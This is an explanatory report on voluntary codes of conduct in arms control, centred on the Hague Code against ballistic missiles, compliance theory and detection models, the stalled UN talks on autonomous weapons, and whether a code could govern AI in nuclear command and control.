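# Codes of conduct for nuclear and military technology: what they have achieved and whether they could limit AI

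## What is a code of conduct, and why do states use one instead of a treaty?

A code of conduct is a written set of rules that states, companies or professionals accept voluntarily and that is not legally binding. Governments have written such codes for missile tests, warships that meet at sea, arms exports and the protection of nuclear material. The best known in the nuclear field is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, whose 144 subscribing states promise to tell one another before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket.

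Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence to the systems that control nuclear weapons, and some lawyers want a code of conduct for those systems too. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, sees only a remote chance of a treaty on them and proposes a non-binding text modelled on the Hague code.

### Politically binding promises

Diplomats call the promises in a code politically binding. This means that a government has publicly accepted them and other governments expect it to keep them, but breaking them does not break the law. The phrase appears in the 1986 document of the Stockholm conference on military confidence-building in Europe: "The measures adopted in this document are politically binding." *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (Kartchner and Pitman, 2002) quotes this sentence to show how states keep a written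 agreement from becoming a treaty by stating their intention in the text or the negotiating record. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a framework for relations between East and West, has a paragraph to the same effect, but Western governments still frequently accused the Soviet Union of violating its human rights provisions.

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that clarifies and develops international law, is now trying to define this kind of agreement. In June 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented the drafting committee's provisional wording, which requires a written agreement, made by states or international organisations, that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. The committee added "as such" because a non-binding agreement may still matter indirectly in law, for instance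 as evidence of how its participants read an existing treaty. The committee also avoided treaty vocabulary by calling states "participants" instead of "parties".

Enforceability is a poor way to tell a treaty from a code of conduct. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, argued that agreements are non-binding because they are political or fall under domestic law, not because nobody can enforce them. Treaties are also hard to enforce. Kartchner and Pitman point out that very few specify remedies for violations, and that an injured state can mostly only withdraw, impose sanctions, rearm or, at the extreme, go to war. Breaking a treaty is a legal wrong, unlike breaking a code, but in either case any penalty has to come from other governments.

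A treaty creates legal obligations and usually sets out how a party may leave. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required six months' notice of withdrawal.

A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, which the state that declared it can end at will. It needs no partner and no text beyond a public statement. France's announcement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific appeared to be a moratorium, but in 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that the French statements could bind France in law. Governments therefore cannot assume that their unilateral promises carry no legal obligation.

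A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or contact between states, such as notice of a missile test, meant to stop one from misreading the other. These measures can be legally binding or voluntary. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of missile launches, while subscribers to the Hague Code give such notice voluntarily. Many codes consist largely of confidence-building measures.

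The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution for its whole membership, so the resolution can address a state that voted against it, whereas a code covers only those that sign up. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a resolution that its drafters did not mean to be binding, though some scholars now hold that parts of it have become customary law. Lawyers call it hardening when a voluntary rule becomes binding national or international law.

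An unwritten norm has no agreed text, so its limits are hard to know. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives the example of American and Israeli intelligence services, which share information and also spy on each other. Both sides tolerated some spying, but American officials thought a paid agent inside a friend's intelligence service went beyond it. The two governments had signed informal accords from 1951 onwards, but even with these it was difficult to tell a serious violation from what Lipson calls "normal cheating".

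### The parts of a code

The main thing a code adds to a norm is a written rule. Most codes begin with general principles, such as a promise to act responsibly, and explain the code's purpose and its relation to existing law. They then set out specific commitments, such as telling other states the type of missile, the time window, the launch area and the direction before a test. A neighbour that detects a launch then knows whether a notice preceded it.

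Reporting gives subscribers something to discuss. Under the Hague Code, each state declares its policies on missiles and space rockets every year, along with the number and general class of those it launched the year before. A contact point, usually one government or office, collects the notices and reports and passes them on. Regular meetings let subscribers ask about gaps. Finally, a code needs a way to revise its text. This is simpler than amending a treaty, which in the United States generally requires another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

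Codes usually include little verification, meaning ways for one party to check whether another is keeping its promises. This is an obvious weakness, but Kartchner and Pitman count it as an attraction, because looser transparency measures can replace the detailed definitions and inspection rules that take years to negotiate.

### Why governments choose the weaker form

Lipson argues that states make treaties to make their promises more credible, because each government publicly stakes its reputation on keeping them. Informal agreements are useful because they put less of that reputation at stake. Governments choose them to avoid a visible national pledge, to get around obstacles to ratification, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change or renounce the agreement later. Such agreements can still deal with major issues, as when one ended the Cuban missile crisis.

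Ratification can hold up a treaty for years after negotiators have finished. When the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty to cut American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in April 2000, it required the United States to first ratify a further set of agreements, some of them on missile defence. Almost two years later, Kartchner and Pitman reported that the US government had not even sent these agreements to the Senate. By contrast, the American and Soviet presidents started large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 through public statements alone.

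Congress amended the law in 1993 so that a president may not cut American forces "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation. An American president therefore has more freedom to make informal promises about how forces behave than about how large they are.

Uncertainty is another reason to choose a code, and probably the most important one for new technology. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as combining precise rules, legal obligation and a third party with authority over them, such as a court. Law becomes softer as any of these weakens, so a code can be as precise as a treaty and softer only because it is not legally binding. Abbott and Snidal argue that softer arrangements are easier to reach, limit sovereignty less, help different parties compromise and help governments deal with uncertainty. A government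 that cannot tell what a technology will be worth in ten years has good reason not to renounce it by treaty, and risks less with a promise it can revise. Council of Europe slides on non-binding agreements make the same point about fast-moving technology. They add that agreements with a continuing exchange, such as information sharing, may not need legal force, because each side keeps its commitments so that it keeps receiving what the other provides.

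A less familiar explanation, from Guzman and Meyer, is that sanctions hurt the state that imposes them as well as the target. Breaking a binding treaty brings heavier sanctions than breaking a code, which deters more violations but increases the total loss when one happens anyway. Governments that expect some violations whatever the text says may therefore prefer a code, because each violation causes less loss.

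The drawback of a code of conduct is that its promises are less believable than a treaty's. SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was never ratified, but the US State Department announced in March 1981 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Lipson recounts that the administration went on arguing about the policy for more than a year before President Reagan confirmed it. Even then, Reagan kept criticising the treaty and left unclear which parts the United States would observe, so Moscow could not know exactly what it had been promised.

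Verdier explains in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* why this is hard to fix. A state that wants to cooperate needs to know whether its partner does too, or is waiting to exploit it. Treaty partners can show good faith by going through a long negotiation and a ratification fight, or by accepting a commitment that would be damaging to break. Informal agreements require neither, so they lack this signal. Vague terms also invite conflicting interpretations, with no established channel to resolve them. Allies may take an informal promise as a sign that a government is less serious. Officials may also use informal agreements to avoid scrutiny at home. According to the Council of Europe slides, a non-binding text may not circulate even within the executive.

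A new government can also drop a political promise more easily than a treaty. The difference isn't enormous, because states can withdraw from treaties too. European states have recently left the landmine ban over threats from Russia.

### The treaty route in November 2026

The latest attempt to write binding rules for a military use of AI shows why informal agreements appeal to states. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 parties under which states have agreed protocols on particular weapons. Its review conference in Geneva took up lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. But the convention works by consensus, so a single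 government can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened over a week. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for such rules, but the sequence of drafts is informative regardless. Early in the week a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, and an hour and a half later both had been removed.

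On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. States will decide whether it is binding only after they have drafted it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC (2026)). The agreement did make some progress, since the experts' earlier mandate was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW (2025)) and they now have a whole instrument to draft. Still, the Associated Press, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more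 talks* (2026), described the result as a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules.

A voluntary code might not have passed either. In March 2026 the chair of the expert talks told reporters, in a story that ThePrint carried, that consensus was difficult even on non-binding elements. Under a consensus rule, an objector can block a non-binding text as well as a binding one. A code that states subscribe to one by one avoids this veto but leaves the objectors outside, and with nuclear weapons they may be the very states whose behaviour matters.

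### From sensor to launch order

The Geneva talks concern conventional weapons, not nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the people, procedures, sensors, software and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes orders to its forces. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has its own NC3 system. Crawford notes that no existing treaty mentions NC3 by name.

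The chain begins with satellites and radars that watch for missile launches. Operators, with the help of computers, establish whether a signal is a real attack, where it came from and what it is heading for. They warn whoever has authority over nuclear weapons, which is one person in some states and at least two acting together in others. Planners prepare options and targets long in advance. If the leadership chooses to strike, it sends a coded order, preferably by several routes at once in case an attack has destroyed some of them. The crews of submarines, aircraft or missile sites check that the order is genuine before they carry it out.

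The system must work whenever a legitimate order is given and never otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma because the two aims conflict: an extra check against a mistaken launch can also stop a legitimate order from getting through. States have balanced these aims differently and with different equipment. Much of the American system dates from the Cold War and is combined with newer digital parts, while analysts believe that China's uses mostly twenty-first-century technology. Crawford found no common standard among these systems.

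AI can be used at three points in the chain. It can sift sensor data for signs of an attack (warning), summarize what is known and set out options for commanders and leaders (decision support), and help find and select targets (targeting).

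## How can a rule that nobody enforces change what states do?

No court enforces a code of conduct, so any effect must come from what governments want, what they fear and what their officials do routinely. A code can work through five mechanisms: coordination, reciprocity, reputation, adoption into a state's own orders and laws, and development into a treaty. How much a code needs these mechanisms depends on whether anyone gains by breaking the rule.

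### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

Suppose two warships approach each other in a narrow strait. They will pass safely if both captains turn right or if both turn left, and neither captain cares which. A written rule to turn right lets each captain expect the other to turn right. Turning left would then risk a collision, so both have reason to follow the rule even without a penalty for breaking it. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which each party does best by following the rule once it expects the others to follow it.

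When such a rule fails, the usual causes are unclear wording, poor training or a crew that has never heard of it. A code can deal with these about as well as a treaty can. But the problem changes if one captain wants to frighten the other ship away, because that captain gains from the danger.

Now suppose that two rivals promise to keep a missile away from their shared border. Each is better off secretly deploying it whatever the other does, yet both are safer if both hold back than if both deploy. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, defines a prisoner's dilemma by these two conditions. If the rivals face this choice only once, the only stable outcome is that both cheat.

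Some arms races lie between these two cases. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed them as situations in which a state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the others to do the same. Confidence-building measures may be enough in such situations, since each government mainly needs to know what the other is doing.

### Reciprocity and reputation

When a government could gain by breaking a rule, it needs some reason to expect a loss later. Reciprocity is the most direct reason. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, promise to notify each other before launching missiles. A skips a notice to hide a test, but B's radar detects the missile anyway. B complains and stops sending its own notices, so A's radar crews lose warnings they relied on. If A's government foresees this, it sends the notice.

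The threat fails if B cannot detect the launch, or if A never cared about B's notices. It also works less well in a large group. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes an objection by Ronald Mitchell, who studied oil pollution treaties, that a state that retaliates by breaking the rule also hurts the states that kept it, and may not hurt the violator enough to matter.

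Breaking a rule can also damage a state's reputation with other states, which may then demand more from it in other negotiations. Suppose A launches a missile without giving the notice it promised, and B lets it pass. A third government, C, is negotiating an airspace agreement with A. C hears about the launch, doubts that A will keep its promises, and asks for inspections that it would otherwise have done without. This only happens if C finds out about the missed notice and thinks it is a guide to how A will behave over airspace.

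Both mechanisms therefore depend on information. Dai describes the standard view that international institutions help states cooperate by supplying information about compliance, which makes reciprocity and reputation possible. A code's annual declarations and contact point can provide some of this information. Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) adds that some governments comply only if others do, so regular reviews can reassure them. It also recounts Marc Levy's study of the European acid rain agreements, whose early rules were weak. Levy found that the rules served as a public scoreboard of which governments had accepted the standard, and that this increased the pressure on those that had not. He called it "tote-board diplomacy". Many governments cut pollution by more than the rules required, while others missed the targets.

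### How good does detection have to be?

A state may keep a promise that nobody enforces because getting caught cheating would end the other side's cooperation. In a simple model of this, two states choose in each round whether to keep the promise or cheat. While both keep it, each earns R per round. A state that cheats earns a larger amount, T, per round until the other side detects it, which has a probability of q in any one round. After detection, cooperation ends for good and the cheater earns only P per round, which is less than R. Governments care less about the future than about the present, so the model multiplies each payoff by d, a number between 0 and 1, for every round of delay. A patient government has a d close to 1.

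Keeping the promise forever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d).

Let V be the value of cheating. The cheat earns T now. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and the cheat starts the next round with the same prospects, worth V. With probability q the other side notices, and the cheat earns P in every later round, worth P/(1 − d). So:

V = T + d[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − d)]

The promise holds if R/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Solving for V and rearranging gives:

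dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)

The right side weighs the extra profit from a round of cheating, and the left side weighs the loss of cooperation by the chance of being caught. Dividing by d(R − P) gives the lowest chance of detection that makes the promise self-enforcing:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the required chance of detection per round, q, is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. Keeping the promise is worth 30. Cheating is worth about 38 if the chance of detection is 5%, so the promise fails, and about 24 if it is 20%, so the promise holds. If d falls to 0.5, the required q rises to 1, which means the promise holds only if detection is certain. A bigger gain from cheating also raises the required q, as the last column shows.

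| Weight on the next round (d) | Detection needed per round if T = 5 | Detection needed per round if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 43% | impossible |
| 0.5 | 100% | impossible |

Dasdan proves that the same condition holds for any number of parties, and a computer has checked the proof. He also shows that, if a party that cheats can always get at least P, no other arrangement based on public signals is better at keeping everyone cooperating permanently.

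The model makes several assumptions that may not hold for real governments. It assumes that the payoffs never change and that the cheat faces no sanctions except the end of cooperation. It also assumes that the injured side carries out its threat, although both sides would gain by forgiving and starting again, and that no state is ever wrongly blamed for breaking its promise.

False alarms make cooperation much harder to sustain. Suppose each round carries a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated. With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, the required chance of detection rises from 11% to 21%, because honest behaviour is less rewarding. Even two honest states would cooperate for only 20 rounds on average. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies a remedy for games in which players see each other's behaviour imperfectly. Players collect evidence over many rounds and punish only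 once a statistical test indicates that innocence is unlikely, though this gives a real cheat longer to profit.

The model also assumes that the injured side loses only a little at a time, but a secret military advance might settle the contest before the other side can react. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for a pause in frontier AI development between two rival powers. In his illustrative example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from an open race after detection. A 32% chance of detection in time to respond is enough to remove the gain from cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But if a government cheats anyway, it still succeeds 68% of the time. A chance of detection that is high enough to deter cheating can therefore still give the other side poor protection, which is serious if a single breach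 could be catastrophic.

In Gan's model, the pause can also last only so long, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 months after two years, and the monitoring needed for deterrence eventually costs more than either country gains from the agreement. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but with any fast-moving technology, a promise can become harder to sustain even if both sides have kept it. A software breach is also far harder to detect than a missile launch.

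### Orders, laws and treaties

A rule can also become part of a government's own procedures, and compliance then depends less on whether other states can detect violations. Suppose a defence ministry that has subscribed to a notification code adds a line to its test range's checklist forbidding any countdown until the foreign ministry confirms it has sent the notice. Five years later, an officer who has never read the code stops a countdown because that line is blank. A senior official who wanted to break the promise would have to order an exception, explain it to subordinates and risk a leak.

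Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give two reasons why an unenforced rule can affect what states do. Officials have little time to reconsider whether each rule is worth following, so they follow the existing one unless something important has changed. Bureaucracies also run on standard procedures. Opponents of a rule usually argue about what it means instead of proposing to break it, and anyone who does propose a violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

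Chayes and Chayes were writing about treaties, which many countries treat as part of their own law. A code can get onto a checklist too, but its position is weaker because national courts may be unable to enforce a non-binding agreement (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019, *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*). A parliament can fix this by writing the rule into a statute, but if the rule exists only as a military order, the next minister can cancel it with another order.

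A voluntary code can also harden into binding law. Suppose ten states exchange launch notices under a code for eight years. By then they have agreed on a form, know how much warning is practical and have found that the notices reveal no important secrets. An eleventh state then causes a scare with an unannounced launch. The ten propose a treaty and copy the form into it, and their military staffs have few objections because they already follow the rule. Dinah Shelton, a law professor who led a three-year project on non-binding instruments, listed preparing for later treaties among their uses, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Commitment and Compliance* (2000). The European Union's code on arms exports became binding in this way.

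Most codes are not designed to become binding later. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that in American practice non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and the executive agreements that presidents use instead of treaties. A government that opposes binding rules can also offer a code instead.

### Why high compliance proves little

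Many codes and treaties have excellent compliance records, but this is weak evidence that they change what states do. Downs and colleagues illustrate why with an analogy. A school board member attends orchestra concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75% and in one that has not. She counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music, just as states may have agreed to rules that are easy for them to follow.

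Governments rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect somebody to break, so the agreements that exist are disproportionately easy to keep. Downs and colleagues propose correcting for this by measuring the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, the threat of two rounds of punishment can sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper.

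Examples from nuclear arms control are weak evidence that agreements make states limit their weapons. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II required some cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for total warheads to grow by 50–70%. START later cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty.

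The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, required much more, and Downs and colleagues count it as the arms agreement with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Trade agreements show the same link between deeper commitments and stronger enforcement. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much easier to retaliate against violators.

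States can even comply by accident. Raustiala notes that for most of their history the whaling agreements set quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance appeared nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. In the former Soviet states, economic collapse closed factories, and the resulting fall in pollution brought those states into perfect compliance with many pollution treaties.

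Chayes and Chayes had already argued that a government's interests are not fixed before it negotiates. Drafting an agreement forces ministries to argue with one another and with foreign officials, which may lead them to discover interests they had not recognised. If so, the talks may have partly shaped what a state "would have done anyway" by the time it signs. Chayes and Chayes accept that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption.

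Chayes and Chayes argue that a promise changes how other states see an act that breaks it. If the Soviet Union had built a large missile defence without the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in place, the United States would have responded with some military or political move. Building one in breach of the treaty would have damaged relations in every area for years. Chayes and Chayes attribute many violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, which punishment does little to fix. They would judge an agreement by whether overall compliance is acceptable given what the agreement is meant to protect.

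Their argument about missile defence is persuasive for a solemn treaty between two superpowers, but less so for a code that few people have heard of. It also leaves a role for punishment, since a broadly hostile reaction is itself a penalty. Dai interprets the evidence of Downs and colleagues as showing that the expectation of punishment for a dramatic breach helped to keep some American-Soviet arms agreements in force, even though their texts had no enforcement provisions.

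The ozone agreements show how hard it is to separate the two views. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Belarus and Bulgaria reported that they were not meeting the limits of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. According to Raustiala, a committee worked out plans with them without treating them as offenders, which is what Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But the fund paying for their transition withheld money for new projects until the committee approved the plans, and Raustiala considers withholding the money critical to the outcome.

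### Do binding promises work better?

Researchers have tried to compare binding and non-binding agreements directly, mostly on environmental problems. Köppel and Sprinz review the earlier studies, which reached different conclusions. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff argued in 1998 that non-binding agreements had changed behaviour more effectively than binding ones. Breitmeier, Young and Zürn found in 2006 that a binding legal form made international institutions more effective. In 2011, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young found that states complied at best slightly better with binding rules, but that non-binding rules were more successful at solving the underlying problem.

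Köppel and Sprinz then examined the question using pollution measurements from 1990 to 2007 for European rivers that cross borders. Rivers are a hard case because the upstream country pays for the clean-up and the downstream country gets the benefit. After allowing for wealth, democracy, trade and EU membership, they found that binding agreements improved water quality, while non-binding ones had no detectable effect. Binding agreements with precise obligations, monitoring and ways to settle disputes appeared to work best. That last result is fragile because only the Danube basin had such agreements, and an analysis of the Danube alone found no clear effect.

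This is good evidence against relying on a non-binding promise where one side bears the burden. Selection may still explain part of the result, because countries that already meant to clean up their rivers may have been more willing to sign a binding agreement. Water pollution is also easy to measure, unlike most secret military activity.

Whether an agreement is legally binding is only one of its features. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* calls the comparative studies equivocal but says that precise obligations and effective procedures for dealing with non-compliance are essential. Bodansky's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* adds transparency and accountability, and warns that making an agreement binding can backfire if it leads governments to stay out or promise less. A precise code with regular reports might therefore achieve more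 than a vague treaty, especially if the states that matter would never sign a strict treaty.

### Four tests for a code

The first test of any code is whether states changed their behaviour. The evidence has to come from launches, deployments, exports or orders, because signatures and speeches do not show a change, and new regulations show only that a government has begun to act. A code can change behaviour even when states do not fully comply. A state that promises to halve a dangerous practice and cuts it by 40% has broken its promise, but it has changed far more than a state that keeps a promise to carry on as before.

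Any change must then be measured against a baseline, and Downs and colleagues suggest either the situation when the parties signed or the trend before that date. Both are crude, because a state may have been about to stop for its own reasons, such as an ageing weapon or a shrinking budget. Comparing states that sign with those that don't helps somewhat, but the states that sign are usually those that find the rule easiest to keep.

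How much a party gave up to follow the code shows what kind of problem the code dealt with. A rule that requires no sacrifice can still save lives, as with the two warships in the strait. But its success is little evidence that a government would give up a weapon, a test or a military advantage to keep a promise. Showing that would require a case in which a government kept its word although it would have gained by breaking it.

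A code of conduct is hardest to keep in a crisis. A government that expects war within weeks cares less about cooperation in ten years, which lowers d in the model, and it may see a large advantage in surprise, which raises T. With the payoffs used above, a fall in d from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the chance of detection needed to sustain the promise from 11% to 43%. If T also rises from 5 to 9, even certain detection is not enough. Reciprocity and reputation are therefore weakest when a breach would do the most harm. Standing orders and trained habits may hold up better, because crews already know them and can follow them without a new decision. Many codes have never faced a serious crisis, so even a long record of compliance is weak evidence of how governments would behave in one.

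## What has the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles achieved?

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which began in 2002, is the only multilateral agreement devoted to ballistic missiles. These missiles burn their fuel in the first few minutes, then coast and fall towards the target. The code's subscribers now routinely announce long-range tests and space launches, but there is much less evidence that the code has kept any government from building missiles.

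### From an export-control group to 145 states

The code was a fallback from more ambitious ideas. *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen, 2022) traces it to 1987, when the Soviet Union suggested opening the new American-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles to all countries. The United States later studied the idea and rejected it, partly because officials doubted that anyone could negotiate or verify such a ban. Canada reportedly proposed a global ban on medium-range missiles, but by 1995 it was clear that none of Canada's partners supported it.

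In August 1998, North Korea launched a rocket over Japan. Export controls had cut many missile programmes off from Western technology, but North Korea was building its own missiles and selling the means to make them. Governments began looking for ways to reduce the demand for missiles as well as the supply, and Britain suggested a politically binding code.

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their missile export controls, drafted the code between 1999 and 2001. They then handed it to European governments, which opened the talks to all countries. In February 2002, 86 countries discussed the draft in Paris, and 96 did so in Madrid in June. Delegates argued over whether to ban military ballistic missiles and whether to include cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft. Denmark issued a final text that did neither, and 93 states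 subscribed at the launch in The Hague that November.

Van Diepen, who worked on missile policy at the US State Department at the time, explains that the drafters avoided a treaty because it would have needed formal verification and ratification. With this approach, they produced a code in three years.

The code had 145 members by 2025, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025). The foundation is a French research institute that runs an EU-funded project to support the code. India joined in 2016, so five of the nine nuclear-armed states are now members. China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not, and neither is Iran. By some estimates the Middle East accounts for 90% of the ballistic missiles fired in combat between 1945 and 2017, yet only four states there have joined (Iraq, Jordan, Qatar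 and Türkiye).

### What subscribers promise

Subscribers promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles, and to reduce their holdings "where possible". The drafters chose these words because states that relied on missiles would never have accepted a ban, while approving missiles for everyone would have encouraged their spread. The promise is almost impossible to break, because a government can test a new missile every month and still claim that its security allowed no more restraint.

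One clause is firmer and bars subscribers from supporting missile programmes in countries that may be seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in breach of their treaty obligations.

The reporting duties are more concrete. Each subscribing state makes an annual declaration that covers its policies as well as its launches, so even a state without missiles has something to declare. The launches it lists should match its pre-launch notifications (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019). Other subscribers can therefore compare the two and find discrepancies, but they can't detect a launch this way if the state left it out of both.

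If France plans to test a missile from a submarine, an official fills in a form on a restricted website that Austria manages for the subscribers. Besides the usual details of type, time, place and direction, the form may also state whether there will be one launch or several (Maitre 2023, *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*). The other subscribers receive the notice at once. In each capital, somebody then has to pass it to the radar crews, preferably through an office that is staffed day and night. When a crew detects the missile, it can compare the time, place and direction with the notice.

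The last part of this chain failed in 1995. On 25 January, Russian radar operators reportedly detected a rocket that seemed to be heading for Moscow and took it for an American missile fired from a submarine. Russian forces went on alert, and aides readied President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The object was a Norwegian sounding rocket, which carries scientific instruments up and falls back to earth. Norway had announced the launch, but Maitre reports that the Russian foreign ministry did not forward the notice to the services that needed it.

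The incident shows how dangerous an unexplained launch can be. It also shows that a launch notice is useless if diplomats don't pass it on, and an international code can do little about that. Subscribers to the Hague Code still have not settled whether sounding rockets need a notice, so a government could follow the code today without announcing the same kind of launch.

### How well do subscribers comply?

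Outsiders cannot measure compliance properly, because the declarations and notifications are on the restricted website. Brockmann and Héau point out in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that subscribers also do not publish how many they file each year.

The only public percentages for compliance with the code come from Germany, which gave a rate of 66.9% for 2017 and 73.1% for 2018. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique labels these as pre-launch notifications, but it cites them in a passage on annual declarations. They fit declarations better, because calculating a notification rate would require knowing how many launches went unannounced. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that about a third of subscribers filed declarations in 2005 and more than two-thirds did a few years later. If the German figures refer to declarations,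 more than a quarter of subscribers missed theirs in 2018.

Much of the improvement came from states without missiles or space rockets. In 2004 the subscribers introduced a simplified declaration for these states, called a "nil form". Maitre and Meyzonnade call the record of states that do have missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory", but they give no figure, and they wrote for the foundation's EU-funded project.

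Some notices arrive too late to be of much use. Russia reportedly sent one only a few hours before it tested an anti-satellite missile in November 2021. The late notice did not break the code, which sets no deadline.

Other launches get no notice at all. The code's text mentions no minimum range, which implies that it covers every ballistic missile able to carry a weapon of mass destruction. But the United States and Russia have a tacit understanding that they will not notify launches of missiles with a range below 500 km, and neither sends notices for its short-range missiles, such as Russia's Iskander. This does little harm between two countries so far apart, but it would matter more between India and Pakistan or on the Korean peninsula, where a missile of that range can reach the other side's capital.

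Germany tried to narrow these differences by sending subscribers a questionnaire on what they thought they had to notify. In response, the United States cited an informal 2003 agreement at the 2019 annual meeting, under which states would avoid formal clarifications and each devise its own approach. In practice, each subscriber therefore decides for itself what the code requires it to notify.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine strained the code more than anything before it. Delegates walked out of the annual meeting in May 2022, and it ended a day early because they could not agree on whether the public statement should mention the invasion. Countries still exchanged notifications, including for missile tests, which was an achievement when many other contacts had broken down. But this required little of either side, since a government that tests a long-range missile usually wants its rivals to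 know that it is only a test. In this respect, giving notice of a launch is more like following a rule for two ships in a strait, which helps both sides, than like promising to give up a weapon.

### Fewer missile states, more types of missile

The code's main purpose is to curb the spread of ballistic missiles. Brockmann and Héau count 34 states with ballistic missiles in 2002 and at least 27 in 2022. But the number of types of ballistic missile in service rose significantly over the same period, as a few states with large programmes kept adding new ones. The number of states with cruise missiles, which the code does not cover, rose from 3 to at least 25.

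Even the first of these trends is uncertain, because counts depend on how "capability" is defined. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique counted 40 states with ballistic missile capability in 2025.

If the number did fall, the code probably had little to do with it. Brockmann and Héau point to the many states that retired old Soviet missiles, a process that began well before 2002. Van Diepen reports that about 13 countries had already lost their ballistic missiles by the late 1990s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the strategic missiles they had inherited from the Soviet Union, and several former Warsaw Pact members scrapped theirs, mostly with American help. This earlier trend, one of the baselines that Downs and colleagues suggest, is enough to explain any decline after 2002.

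Another encouraging trend is a drop in transfers of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, but export controls, rather than the Code, could explain it. Maitre and Meyzonnade attribute the drop to a collective effort together with tighter controls. They add that the drop gave governments more reason to build missiles at home, and some states learned to do so as a result.

Supporters of the code also cite a resolution in its favour that the UN General Assembly votes on every two years. The resolution received 161 votes in 2004 and 172 in 2024. These votes show that governments approve of the code, but most of those governments have no ballistic missiles and give up nothing by voting for it.

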